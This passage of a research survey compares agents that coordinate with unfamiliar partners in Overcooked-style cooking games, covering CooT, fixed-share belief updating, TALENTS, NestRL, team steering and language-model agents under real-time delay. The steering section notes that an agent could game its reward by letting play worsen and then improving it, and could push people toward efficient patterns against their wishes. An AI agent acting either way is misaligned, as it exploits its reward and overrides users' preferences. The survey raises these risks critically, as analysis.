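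The scores over time are more direct evidence of adaptation. Averaged over the kitchens, CooT improved during the first 15 games and then held steady, while the other agents improved little or inconsistently. In Coordination Ring it scored 29.6 in the first game, about the same as a GAMMA agent, and about 42 in games two to five. In Counter Circuit it improved more slowly, from 21.3 in the first game to an average of 22.7 over the first ten and 28.3 over all fifty. The record stops growing after the fifth game, so any later gain has to come from better records. Perhaps a well-played game reveals more about how to work with the partner than a game full of collisions.

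Other ways of adapting did worse. Wang and colleagues let one Hidden-Utility agent keep training during the 50 games, but it averaged 41.3 in Coordination Ring, against 41.1 for the version with fixed weights. Fifty games are very little data for reinforcement learning. PLASTIC, which looks for the most similar known partner, scored 19.4 in the same kitchen, about half CooT's score.

More history did not always help CooT. Its average score in Coordination Ring rose from 33.9 with a record of one game to 34.4 with three and 41.1 with five, then fell to 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues think that older games become misleading because CooT played differently in them. This is plausible, but scores in this kitchen typically varied by about four points between training runs, so the evidence that five games is best is weak.

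### CooT with people

In the human study, 36 people played Coordination Ring with four agents. Each person played eight games in a row with each agent. The order of the agents was random, and players didn't know which agent was which. Playing eight games in a row gave CooT time to build up a record. In most human studies of Overcooked, people play only one game with each agent.

| Agent | Mean score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best partner |
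|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Maximum Entropy | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Hidden-Utility | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |

Half of the participants, 18 people, preferred CooT. If everyone had chosen at random among the four agents, the chance of 18 or more picking it would be about one in a thousand, so the preference is probably real, at least in this kitchen. CooT's lead in score is about half a soup per game, and Wang and colleagues report no significance test for it.

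It is less clear that people preferred CooT because it adapted. They rated it only slightly more adaptive than the Maximum Entropy agent, which keeps no record of earlier games. In written comments, nine people said that CooT adapted, and three to five said so of each other agent. But 13 of the comments about CooT were negative, compared with 11 for the Maximum Entropy agent. One participant thought CooT was best at the beginning and became confusing later. The paper gives only average scores over the eight games, so we cannot tell whether teams with CooT improved faster than other teams. People were also learning, and the imitation agent scored nearly twice as much with them as with programs.

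Reading the record did not noticeably slow the agent down. CooT took 2.4 milliseconds to choose a move, compared with about 1.8 for the population-trained agents. The participants' games ran at about five timesteps per second, so each timestep lasted about 200 milliseconds.

### Flat curves with unfamiliar teammates

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, found almost no adaptation. Their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses OvercookedV2, the version with hidden recipes and a limited view. For each kitchen, they took 80 teammates from four population methods, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. They trained a new learner with each teammate and saved the first 100 timesteps of every game as it learned. They discarded runs that ended badly or improved little, which left about 150 million timesteps per kitchen.

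One transformer was trained on these histories with Algorithm Distillation. Another was trained with DPT, using the fully trained learner's choices in place of the optimal actions. Both could use 500 timesteps of history, or about five of the shortened games.

The test teammates were hand-written programs from four families, with five versions of each:

- **Recipe-aware** cooks look up the recipe and try to follow it, but contribute little on their own.
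- **Territorial** cooks stay in one part of the kitchen. Some versions can block narrow passages, hoard items or do almost nothing.
- **Assembly-line** cooks specialize in stages of the work, such as filling pots or plating and delivering.
- **Greedy** cooks compare eight possible tasks at every timestep and choose the one with the best balance of value and distance.

Each agent played 100 games with each teammate. The table shows the average over the four families in the six familiar kitchens. A wrong delivery subtracts 20 points, so scores can be negative.

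| Kitchen | Algorithm Distillation | DPT | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 5.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

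On average, the trained agents did no better than an agent that acts at random. In two unfamiliar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 2.6 and DPT 6.9, compared with 8.0 for random play. Over the 100 games, every method's scores changed little between the first 20 games and the last 20.

Random play does well because some teammates don't need help. In four of the six kitchens, a greedy cook paired with a random agent scored between 35 and 40. The cook fetched the ingredients, cooked the soup and delivered it alone, and the random agent's only effect was to get in the way occasionally. In the same kitchens, both trained agents scored exactly 40.0 with the greedy cook and zero with recipe-aware and territorial cooks.

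These scores suggest that the teammates determined the result. Two networks with different training targets had the same average, to one decimal place, in all four kitchens, and an idle agent that stayed out of the way might have matched them. An average made up of teammates who always earn 40 and teammates who always earn nothing cannot rise over time, so flat curves in that case are weak evidence that the agents cannot adapt.

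The two wide kitchens are more informative because they left plenty of room for improvement. Even greedy cooks earned almost nothing there with a random partner. Both trained agents did better than random play in the wide Demo Cook kitchen but much worse in the wide Test-Time kitchen, where DPT lost 23.4 points per game alongside recipe-aware cooks, more than one wrong soup loses. This kitchen alone pulls the trained agents' overall averages down to the level of random play. The agents did not improve reliably in either wide kitchen.

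Jing and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Longer history.** In the wide Test-Time kitchen, extending the history from 500 to 2,000 timesteps changed Algorithm Distillation's score from −7.9 to −8.8 and DPT's from −15.9 to −8.7. Even 10,000 timesteps brought only modest gains.
- **Larger networks.** Tripling the number of layers and training five times as long raised scores slightly, but the curves stayed flat.
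- **Visible teammate actions.** Telling the network what the teammate had just done raised the scores in the same kitchen to −3.6 and −11.8. Elsewhere the effect was small or inconsistent.
- **Recurrent memory.** Replacing the transformer in Algorithm Distillation with a recurrent network made little difference.
- **A different objective.** An agent trained to maximize the score, using the same data, averaged 8.3 with unfamiliar teammates and also failed to improve during play.

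### Why the two studies disagree

CooT's test partners were much more like its training partners than ICRL4AHT's were. All the test partners and 21 of the 36 training partners came from the same procedure, with private rewards built from the same kinds of event. Wang and colleagues note that the best responders from training did badly with the test partners, so memorizing those responders would not have been enough. Still, the test partners differed from the training partners in familiar ways. In ICRL4AHT, by contrast, hand-written and learned teammates typically chose different actions in more than half of situations.

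Jing and colleagues tested this explanation by pairing their agents with new learned teammates. Scores in familiar kitchens were moderately better, but the agents still barely improved as the games went on. Unfamiliar teammates therefore explain some of the low scores but probably not the lack of adaptation. CooT's result with people also suggests that it can work with partners from outside its training procedure, although that result comes from only one simple kitchen.

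The training target is a less likely explanation than it first appears, because in ICRL4AHT, DPT learned to predict the actions of an agent that had finished training with a particular teammate, which is close to CooT's best-response target. One difference is that CooT's training records show mostly skilled play, while the ICRL4AHT records come from agents that were still learning. Neither study isolated the effect of this difference.

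Another possibility is that the training did not work well. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) warns that Algorithm Distillation needs histories from thousands of learning runs, and that a network's ability to use them can fade as training continues, leaving it with fixed behavior. ICRL4AHT has about 10,000 histories per kitchen, but from only 80 teammates. CooT's training succeeded with 36 partners, so the number of partners alone cannot explain the difference.

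The hand-written teammates may also have given the agents little reason to adapt. CooT's test partners were selected because their best responders behaved differently, and Wang and colleagues report each best responder's score. Jing and colleagues don't report how high an agent could score with their teammates. If no agent can score with a cook who blocks the corridor, recognizing the blocker will not improve an agent's score.

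The limited view may be the most important difference, but neither study varied it. In the original Overcooked, CooT's record shows the whole kitchen at every timestep. The ICRL4AHT agents see only a 5 × 5 area around themselves, so their records omit the teammate whenever it is outside that area. Revealing the teammate's actions restores only part of this information, because "interact" could mean picking up an onion or delivering a soup, depending on where the teammate is standing. The agents must also track the changing recipe, so a poor score may come from misreading either the recipe or the teammate. Testing the same agents with a full view would show how much of the failure comes from missing information.

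## When the partner changes strategy during the task

In most of the experiments so far, simulated partners kept the same habits throughout the task, but people often change theirs. Someone who has been filling pots may start delivering soup because several soups are ready, because they are bored, or because the agent keeps blocking the onions. Researchers call such a partner *non-stationary*.

How the agent should respond depends on why the person changed strategy. If the person would have switched anyway, the agent only has to notice quickly and respond well. If the person switched because of something the agent did, the agent's next move will affect the person's behaviour again. An agent that simply follows may end up adjusting to a strategy that its own moves keep changing.

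### When past evidence becomes a burden

An agent that updates its belief with Bayes' rule gives old moves as much weight as new ones, which is sensible if the partner never changes strategy. Suppose the agent considers two types of cook, one who fills pots and one who delivers soup, and each move favours one type by 3 to 1. After 30 pot-filling moves, the odds are 3³⁰ to 1, or about 206 trillion to one. If the partner then starts delivering, each delivering move divides the odds by 3, so the agent needs 30 of them to return to even odds. The agent takes longer to detect a change when it has observed the old strategy for longer.

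The *fixed-share* rule avoids this. After each update, it takes a share α of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all K types:

wₖ = (1 − α) · w̃ₖ + α/K.

Here w̃ₖ is the weight of type k after the ordinary update and wₖ is its weight after sharing. Sharing amounts to assuming that the partner picks a new type at random with probability α at each step.

With α at 5%, the probability that the person fills pots levels off at 0.96. When the person switches to delivering soup, the probability of "delivers soup" rises from 0.04 to 0.12, 0.31 and then 0.57, passing one half on the third move that fits the new role.

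Fixed-share updating also makes it easier for odd moves to mislead the agent. After 30 consistent moves, one stray move barely changes the belief under plain Bayesian updating, but it lowers the fixed-share belief from 0.96 to 0.88, and a second lowers it to 0.69. If a pot-filler makes a delivering move one time in four, three in a row will occur by chance about once every 84 moves, and each time the agent will wrongly conclude that the person has switched. A smaller α causes fewer false alarms but slows the response to a real change. The best value depends on how often the person switches, which the agent doesn't know in advance.

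### TALENTS

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, built an agent around this rule and called it TALENTS. The longer paper on the method, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), describes it in four steps:

1. **Learn a space of strategies.** A variational autoencoder, the kind of model that GAMMA uses, reads 50 timesteps of a simulated cook's play and compresses them into eight numbers. It learns to predict the cook's next 50 actions from those numbers and the current situation.
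2. **Divide the space into clusters.** A standard algorithm groups similar strategies and chooses the number of groups. In one kitchen it found 11.
3. **Train the agent with each cluster.** In every practice game, the model generates a partner from one cluster and tells the agent which cluster it is. For each cluster, the agent learns a set of adjustments that make some of its actions more likely and others less likely.
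4. **Infer the cluster during play.** With a new partner, every cluster predicts the partner's next action. The agent raises the weights of clusters that predicted well, applies the fixed-share rule, and responds to the cluster with the highest weight.

The number of clusters affects the agent's score. In the kitchen with 11 clusters, the agent scored 866. It scored 651 with a single cluster and 649 with 16.

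TALENTS sets α to 40%, far above the 5% in the example. It also weakens each piece of evidence by raising the predicted probability of the partner's action to the power 0.2, so odds of 3 to 1 become about 1.25 to 1. Sharing then removes 40% of any cluster's lead at each step, so an observation keeps less than a tenth of its effect after five steps. In the two-type example, an agent with these settings would change its estimate of the partner's type on the second contrary move. TALENTS therefore relies mainly on the partner's last few actions. This is less risky than relying on a few single movements, because each action is a whole task, such as "pick up a plate", which reveals more than a step to the left.

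#### What the guarantee covers

The fixed-share rule comes with a limit on *regret*, which here means the agent's total prediction error minus that of an ideal predictor who always knew which cluster to use. If the ideal predictor divides a game of T timesteps into m stages and picks one of N clusters for each stage, the regret grows at most in proportion to

√( T · (m ln N + m ln(T/m)) ).

For a game of 2,400 timesteps with 11 clusters and one partner switch, the limit is low compared with the length of the game. If the partner switches every ten timesteps, the limit is nearly eight times as high and guarantees little.

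The limit assumes that the designer has chosen the best α for the number of switches, but nobody knows that number before the game. For one switch in 2,400 timesteps, the best α would be far smaller than 0.4. The limit also applies to errors in predicting the partner's actions, not to the number of soups. The longer paper states that when the partner uses a new strategy, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest known one. This doesn't follow from the limit on prediction errors, and the best response to the closest known strategy may still be wrong for the new one.

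The calculation also treats the partner's moves as fixed. It compares the agent with a better predictor of those same moves, without accounting for how the partner would have moved if the agent had acted differently. The guarantee therefore suits a partner who switches strategy independently of the agent, but is much less informative about one who reacts to the agent.

#### Tests with programs and people

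The team tested TALENTS in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. The table shows the agents' average scores when paired with 12 unfamiliar programs that had built-in preferences, such as washing plates or avoiding the grill. All three agents learned from the same population of simulated partners. The last column shows the scores of an ordinary best response to that population.

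| Layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Population best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In Ring, the difference between TALENTS and the population best response is within the margin of error. In Forced Coordination, TALENTS trained with many weak partners that rarely helped complete an order, so it had few successes to learn from. Its training also sampled low-scoring partners more often, which made the problem worse.

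To test the fixed-share rule, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had different preferences. A version of TALENTS without the rule kept responding to the partner who had left, and scored lower in the second half. Li, Shi and colleagues attribute this to an "irrecoverably strong bias" towards the original partner. The agent did not cause the change in partner, because the researchers had fixed the time of the swap in advance.

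In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with each type of agent, in Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination. The game ran at ten timesteps per second, but people made only three or four moves per second, so the researchers slowed the agents down to match. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003). People also rated it more fluent and trustworthy than the population best response. The researchers excluded inactive players and careless survey answers, which left about 86 people in the score analysis and 64 in the rating analysis, judging from the reported statistics.

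Four minutes is long enough for people to change strategy, but the study did not record whether they did. It also did not pair people with the version of TALENTS that lacks the sharing rule. The agent's advantage with people could therefore come from its clusters and training rather than from how it handles switches.

### Recovering between games

CooT, the agent that reads a record of its last five games, needs no special rule for switches because old games drop out of the record. Wang and colleagues tested this in Coordination Ring with three kinds of simulated partner. The active partner lost reward for staying on the same tile, the still partner earned reward for doing so, and the dish-averse partner avoided picking up dishes. After CooT had played several games with one partner, the researchers switched to another and counted how many games CooT needed to reach its usual score with the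 new partner.

| Partners | Games to recover after the switch | Games to recover after the reverse switch |
|---|---|---|
| Active, then still | 6 | 5 |
| Active, then dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still, then dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

CooT recovered in 3.67 games on average. Each game lasted 200 timesteps, so the average recovery took more than 700 timesteps and the slowest took 1,200. At the human study's speed of five timesteps per second, that is about two and a half minutes for the average recovery and four minutes for the slowest.

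In two of the six cases, CooT recovered only in the sixth game, the first for which its record contained no games with the old partner. This suggests that the old games were misleading it, as old moves mislead a Bayesian agent, although six cases are too few to be sure. CooT adds a game to its record only after the game ends, so its method suits someone who plays differently today than yesterday but is too slow for someone who stops filling pots halfway through a game.

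### Partners who respond to the agent

An agent that quickly detects a change in strategy can still fail to coordinate if its partner is adapting too. Suppose each salad needs one ingredient from each cook. The agent picks up a tomato for one salad, and the person picks up a lettuce for another. Both notice the mismatch and switch to the other's salad, so they still don't match. If both always switch immediately, they never make a salad. One cook has to stick with their salad while the other switches.

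An agent may also misread the effects of its own behaviour. If it blocks the way to the onions, the person may give up cooking and stand aside. An agent using fixed-share would interpret this as a switch to a passive strategy. It might then take over all the cooking, leaving the person even less to do, which would seem to confirm that the person had become passive.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that, when players repeat the same coordination game, no learning method can guarantee that an agent will cooperate with every adaptive partner. Loftin and Oliehoek suggested limiting the problem to a hierarchy in which each agent only has to reason about partners who reason slightly less deeply than it does.

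NestRL turns this idea into a training method. Its formal model is the *interactive partially observable Markov decision process*. In an ordinary partially observable problem, the agent has a belief about the parts of the world it can't see. The interactive version adds a belief about the partner's mind, including what the partner believes and how those beliefs lead to action. The partner's beliefs may in turn include beliefs about the agent. To stop this from continuing forever, the designers set a number of levels:

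- **Level 0** follows its own plan and pays no attention to its partner.
- **Level 1** works out which plan a level-0 partner is following and adapts to it.
- **Level 2** takes into account that its partner is watching and will adapt to what it does.

Calculating these nested beliefs exactly would take far too long, so Biswas and colleagues train agents one level at a time. They hand-code level-0 cooks that each make only one salad, train each level-1 agent with these cooks, and then freeze it. The level-2 agent trains with a set of frozen level-1 agents. These still adapt during play because they learned to respond to what their partner does.

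This training taught level-1 agents to wait. In 85.5% of episodes, they committed to a salad only after their level-0 partner had. Level-2 agents learned to lead such partners. They committed first in 79.6% of episodes, and when they did, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time.

### Results with adaptive programs

In the main experiment, two cooks stood on opposite sides of a divider and had 40 timesteps to make one of three salads. They played five episodes in a row, so each cook could learn from earlier episodes. The test partners were ten level-1 agents that the ego agent had never met. Biswas and colleagues also trained several existing agent designs in two ways, with either fixed level-0 cooks or adaptive level-1 partners.

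| Agent design | How it represents the partner | Success after training with fixed cooks | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| NestRL | Learned summary of the interaction | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | Guesses which training partner it is playing with | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Ordinary recurrent memory | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does, within one episode | 50% | 70% |
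| LIAMX | Same as LIAM, with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Summary of the previous episode | 44% | 68% |

Every design improved when it trained with adaptive partners, and three did at least as well as NestRL's own design. The training regime therefore seems to matter more than the network. The likely reason is that an agent trained with fixed cooks learns to wait and follow, so two such agents both wait. These agents committed first in only 23% to 46% of the episodes in which a team got an ingredient onto the plate.

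The test favours nested training, though, because the unfamiliar partners came from the same procedure as the level-1 training partners, with different random seeds. The level-2 agents had therefore already practised with cooks who wait. In a foraging game where both agents had to collect the same item together, NestRL succeeded in 86% of episodes with adaptive partners, compared with 58% for the next best agent. The researchers also generated those test partners in the same way as the training partners.

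An earlier short paper, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), reported 90% success for the nested agent with eight unfamiliar partners, and 57.5% for the next best agent. The other agents improved little when they played 25 episodes with each partner instead of five, and they kept switching between recipes.

#### When the partner cannot follow

Leading is harder when the partner can't do what the leader wants. Another version had six salads, and each partner could make only two. NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes and the other designs in 28% to 41%. However, the other designs had trained only with fixed cooks in this version, so the difference could be due to the design, the training, or both.

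Biswas and colleagues describe NestRL's behaviour as probing. It picks up an ingredient, holds it and watches the partner. The partner picked up an ingredient it could use after a median of 12 timesteps when NestRL's ingredient suited it and 29 when it did not, so the delay indicated whether NestRL had chosen a suitable ingredient. NestRL almost always waited until the partner had handled a suitable ingredient before putting its own on the shared plate, a step it couldn't undo.

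Changing course after a bad guess contributed little to the success rate. NestRL's first choice of ingredient suited the partner in 87% of episodes, perhaps because it remembered earlier episodes with the same partner. When the first choice was unsuitable, NestRL switched to a suitable ingredient 61% of the time, and only 21% of those attempts succeeded. Successful changes of course therefore account for less than 2% of all episodes.

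The researchers also gave the task to GPT-6.1, a language model from OpenAI, which chose among ready-made skills and had no training with these partners. It succeeded in 89% of episodes when the partner could make every salad, but only 33% when the partner's abilities were limited. With limited partners, its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. A model with general knowledge of cooking can evidently take the lead without practice, but it is much slower to learn what its partner can do.

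#### Private codes

Freezing the lower levels is also meant to stop agents from inventing private codes, as self-play agents did in the kitchens with hidden recipes. Biswas and colleagues found that agents trained together succeeded every time with their own partner but only 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones. Success fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points for the designs that used nested training.

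They also prove that nested training prevents such codes if the hand-written cooks use none, the lower levels stay frozen, and each learner finds a perfect response to every partner it trains with. The result is weaker than it sounds because they define a code as something that works only with a partner who shares it. Almost by definition, then, an agent that cooperates perfectly with cooks who use no code can't be using one. The proof doesn't rule out other habits that suit every training partner but confuse people.

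### NestRL with people

Twenty-five people played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE. An episode lasted 40 seconds and counted as a success only if the team delivered a salad containing the ingredient the person had picked up. Teams succeeded in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Success tended to rise over the five episodes with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and the difference between these trends was significant (p = .008). On a seven-point scale, people rated NestRL 4.42 and PACE 2.56 for adapting to them. They also felt less rushed with NestRL.

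The result with human partners is encouraging because the training procedure did not generate those partners. But the study did not test PACE or NestRL with the other's training method, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from nested training. When the partners were programs, training PACE with adaptive partners removed its disadvantage.

It is also unclear who adapted to whom. When its partner was a program, NestRL usually chose a salad early and the partner followed. People may have learned to follow it too, which would also have raised the success rate from one episode to the next. The paper does not report how often the person or the agent chose first. A partner that leads consistently may seem adaptive because it is easy to work with.

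### Leading partners toward familiar patterns

An agent can lead more deliberately if it learns which ways of working score well and tries to steer the team toward one of them. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) presents a three-stage method for doing this, called Influence-Based Team Steering.

The researchers first train five teams of agents. An agent earns rewards for the game's score, for variety, and for making a useful action by a teammate more likely. Suppose a model predicts from the current scene that a teammate will put an onion in the pot within four timesteps with probability 0.2. If the agent's action raises this probability to 0.5, the influence reward is the difference, 0.3. Actions that lower the probability earn no influence reward.

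A second network then learns to recognize which of the five teams the last 20 timesteps of play resemble. It gives a probability pₜ(m) for each team m. The researchers combine this with each team's score S(m), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, to estimate how good the current pattern is:

Qₜ = Σ pₜ(m) · S(m), summed over the five teams.

Finally, the agent trains with frozen partners from these teams and earns extra reward whenever Q rises over the next ten timesteps. Suppose only two teams matter, with scores of 0.4 and 0.9. If the probability that play resembles the weaker team falls from 0.8 to 0.3 over ten timesteps, Q rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The agent then earns a steering reward of 0.25, which the researchers halve. They don't penalize the agent when Q falls, so it could in principle gain reward by letting play get worse and then improving it. Keeping the reward small relative to the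 score limits this incentive.

Thirty people tested the method, ten alone with an agent and twenty in pairs with an agent. Each played in three kitchens with each of three agents. Those playing alone scored significantly higher with the steering agent in Pipeline, where onions have to pass through several steps before they reach a pot. They scored 251 with it, compared with 217 with a Maximum Entropy agent and 174 with GAMMA. Pairs did significantly better with the steering agent in Forced Coordination, scoring 479, compared with 435 and 423 with the other two. Sheng and Paleja report no other significant gains over either agent.

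The games paused at each timestep until everyone had chosen an action, so people had time to interpret the agent's hints. In a real-time game, they might miss the hints or find them annoying. The study also didn't test a version of the agent without the steering reward, so the gains may have come partly from better training teams.

### When steering serves the person

A person who only wants to deliver as many soups as possible will probably welcome an agent that shows them a better way. The participants in the NestRL study were in a similar position. They earned a bonus for successful rounds regardless of which salad they made, so they lost nothing by following the agent.

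In a household, by contrast, a person may want to chop the vegetables because they enjoy it, or avoid carrying hot soup because of a sore wrist. An agent that steers people toward patterns ranked by team score would treat both preferences as inefficiencies to correct. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that such an agent could put the task above what its users want, encourage patterns that are efficient but unwelcome, or disrupt the way people already work together. In their study, people still trusted the machine teammates less than the human ones.

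Steering also makes preferences harder to infer. If the agent always stands by the pots, the person will deliver the soup, and the agent may conclude that the person likes delivering. Someone who doesn't follow the agent's lead may be unable to, as in the six-salad kitchen, or may have understood the suggestion and declined it. In either case the agent should often try something else, but it has little incentive to if it is rewarded only for moving the team toward its preferred pattern.

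NestRL tends to hold an ingredient before plating it, which suggests a gentler approach. The agent can propose a plan with an easily reversed move, wait for the person's response, and give way if they choose something else. This takes a few timesteps each time, and it works only if the person can recognize the proposal and has time to refuse.

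## Language-model agents that must act in real time

Most of the agents described so far needed millions or billions of timesteps of practice before they could cook with a stranger. A large language model can start without any because it already has general knowledge of kitchens, and a designer can explain the rules of a new game in the prompt. It can also reason about an unfamiliar partner in ordinary words. For example, it can infer that someone who keeps bringing beef to the counter probably wants help with the lettuce.

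But a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the kitchen changes while it writes. CooT needed 2.4 milliseconds to choose a move. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds on average in an October 2026 test reported in *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026).

### Correct answers that come too late

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the *stale-state problem*, in which the agent reasons from information that is out of date by the time it acts. If each timestep lasts 0.25 seconds and the model takes two seconds to answer, the agent acts on information that is eight timesteps old.

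| Time | Timestep | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 0 | The model receives a description of the kitchen: the pot needs one more onion, and the partner's hands are empty |
| 0.75 s | 3 | The partner picks up an onion |
| 1.75 s | 7 | The partner puts it in the pot, and the soup starts cooking |
| 2.00 s | 8 | The model tells the agent to fetch an onion |
| 3.25 s | 13 | The agent reaches the full pot with an onion it cannot use and no free hand for a dish |

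The answer was right for timestep 0, but at 19 seconds per answer the agent would be 76 timesteps behind, almost four times the cooking time of a soup in the original game.

Pan and colleagues distinguish two delays. *Response latency* is the time from the observation to the model's response. *Action age* is the time from the observation to when the action takes effect, which can be longer because the game may accept actions only at certain times. With timesteps of 0.25 seconds, a response that takes 0.30 seconds misses the first timestep and takes effect at 0.50 seconds. Cutting the latency to 0.26 seconds would not change the action age, but cutting it to 0.24 seconds would reduce the action age to 0.25 seconds.

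To measure how delay affects performance, the researchers gave models the same tasks in six single-player games, including Snake and Tetris, with the game either paused during each response or running. They compared GPT-6.1-sol with Jev, a model that scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing an answer and takes about half a second to respond. With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. With the games running, it averaged 1.51 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 13.51 for Jev. Speed alone was not enough to score well, since the best of the 13 models tested scored only 16.62.

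A human partner probably makes the problem worse. An agent can calculate where a car in a traffic game will be in two seconds because the car keeps its speed, but a person may notice that the agent is standing still and take over the job it is about to choose.

### ProAgent: choosing skills instead of moves

One way to reduce the delay is to ask the model less often. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, let it choose a skill, such as filling a dish with soup, and leave the individual moves to a program. Their agent works in five steps:

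1. A program turns the game state into sentences, such as "Player 0 holds one onion". The prompt also contains the rules, the list of skills and some worked examples.
2. The model analyses the scene, predicts what the partner intends to do and chooses a skill.
3. A checker tests whether the skill is possible. If it isn't, the model works out which condition failed and chooses again.
4. A path-finding program carries out the skill and looks for another route if the partner is in the way.
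5. The agent compares its prediction with what the partner actually did. It then either replaces the wrong prediction in its memory or marks it as wrong.

The last step is a form of in-context adaptation, because the model reads the corrected record before its next choice.

In Cramped Room, the full agent scored 204. It scored 184 without predicting its partner's intent, and 100 when the model had to choose a skill without any written analysis. Most of the benefit therefore came from reasoning about the scene before choosing, while predicting the partner's intent added 20 points, the equivalent of one soup.

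The team also paired ProAgent with five kinds of trained agent. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 126 and 129 from the two starting positions, compared with 96 and 101 for COLE, the next best. From one starting position in Forced Coordination, it scored only 31, half the score of a population-trained agent. When paired with human proxies, ProAgent outscored the other agents in four of the five kitchens.

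Zhang and colleagues did not test ProAgent with people or report the model's response time, so their scores show that it can plan around an unfamiliar program, but not that it could keep up with a person. Even with a correct prediction in the prompt, the model may choose a skill that does not fit that prediction. ProAgent is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026).

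### A large model, a small model and a script

Another approach is to divide the work according to how quickly each part has to happen. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, built an agent with three layers for a version of Overcooked in which the person can talk to the agent:

- **A large model**, GPT-3.5, works out what the person's requests mean, checks whether the agent has carried them out, and replies.
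- **A small model**, a compressed version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chooses among 21 tasks, such as chopping lettuce or serving a soup.
- **A script** turns each task into moves.

A request goes to both models at once. The small model acts on the person's exact words until the large model's interpretation arrives, so the agent can begin responding to a request such as "one more" before it has worked out what the person wants one more of.

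The small model sometimes makes poor choices, so the agent combines its preferences with hand-written values. It picks the task a with the highest value of

log P(a | s) + α · V(a | s),

where P is the probability that the small model gives to the task in state s, V is the task's hand-written value, and α sets how much that value counts. The agent lowers α while a request is outstanding. Suppose the person has asked for chopped tomatoes, and the model gives chopping a probability of 0.6 and serving 0.2. If serving has a value of 1 and chopping 0, the agent will serve only if α is above log 3, or about 1.1. With a smaller α it does as the person asked.

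Sixty volunteers, 15 per kitchen, played with the full agent and with versions that lacked one of the models. The scores below are averages over the four kitchens. A serving action counts as "useful" if it had a positive value when the agent carried it out.

| Agent | Seconds to choose a task after a request | Seconds per move | Mean score with people | Useful serving actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
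| Large model and script | 4.16 | 0.61 | 69 | 27% |
| Small model and script | 2.30 | 0.28 | 81 | 85% |
| All three layers | 1.07 | 0.08 | 116 | 100% |

In a separate test, the large model on its own often overcooked dishes because it responded too slowly. The small model on its own kept making a particular soup after one request for it, even when nobody was ordering it any more. It was also slower than in the full agent, probably because its prompt had to include information that the large model would otherwise have handled.

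The design solves only part of the problem of working with a stranger, because the person can tell the agent what to do. The language model needs no practice in the kitchen, but the researchers had to do much of the preparation by writing task values, skills and scripts for this game.

An agent can also call the slow model only when something is about to go wrong. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes MonTA, in which a fast monitor checks about seven times per second whether the two cooks are about to do the same job or block each other. If they are, the monitor calls a larger model to find an alternative.

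Detecting conflicts was much easier than resolving them. In the team's test scenes, GPT-4o recognized 80% of cases correctly in 0.42 seconds, while a simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of the scene was correct in 92% of cases and took 0.15 seconds. Finding a suitable new job took GPT-4o about two seconds, and it succeeded 68% of the time. Three smaller Llama models were no faster at this and succeeded at most 19% of the time. When two cooks are about to collide, the person may already have stepped aside by the time GPT-4o finds a new job.

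### DPT-Agent: a program that keeps cooking

The agents above still depend on a language model to choose the next task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*. Their DPT-Agent is named after dual process theory, a psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one.

The fast part is a *finite-state machine*, a hand-written program that moves between a fixed set of situations according to rules. By default it works on the order with the least time left, and it never waits for a language model. Meanwhile, the model does three jobs:

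1. **Infer the partner's habits.** It reads the game history and its previous description of the partner, and writes a new description.
2. **Review the agent's own play.** It uses the history and that description to update a short set of guidelines, such as how to avoid burning the beef.
3. **Change the machine's rules.** It writes code that gives the machine urgent tasks, each of which can have a condition attached.

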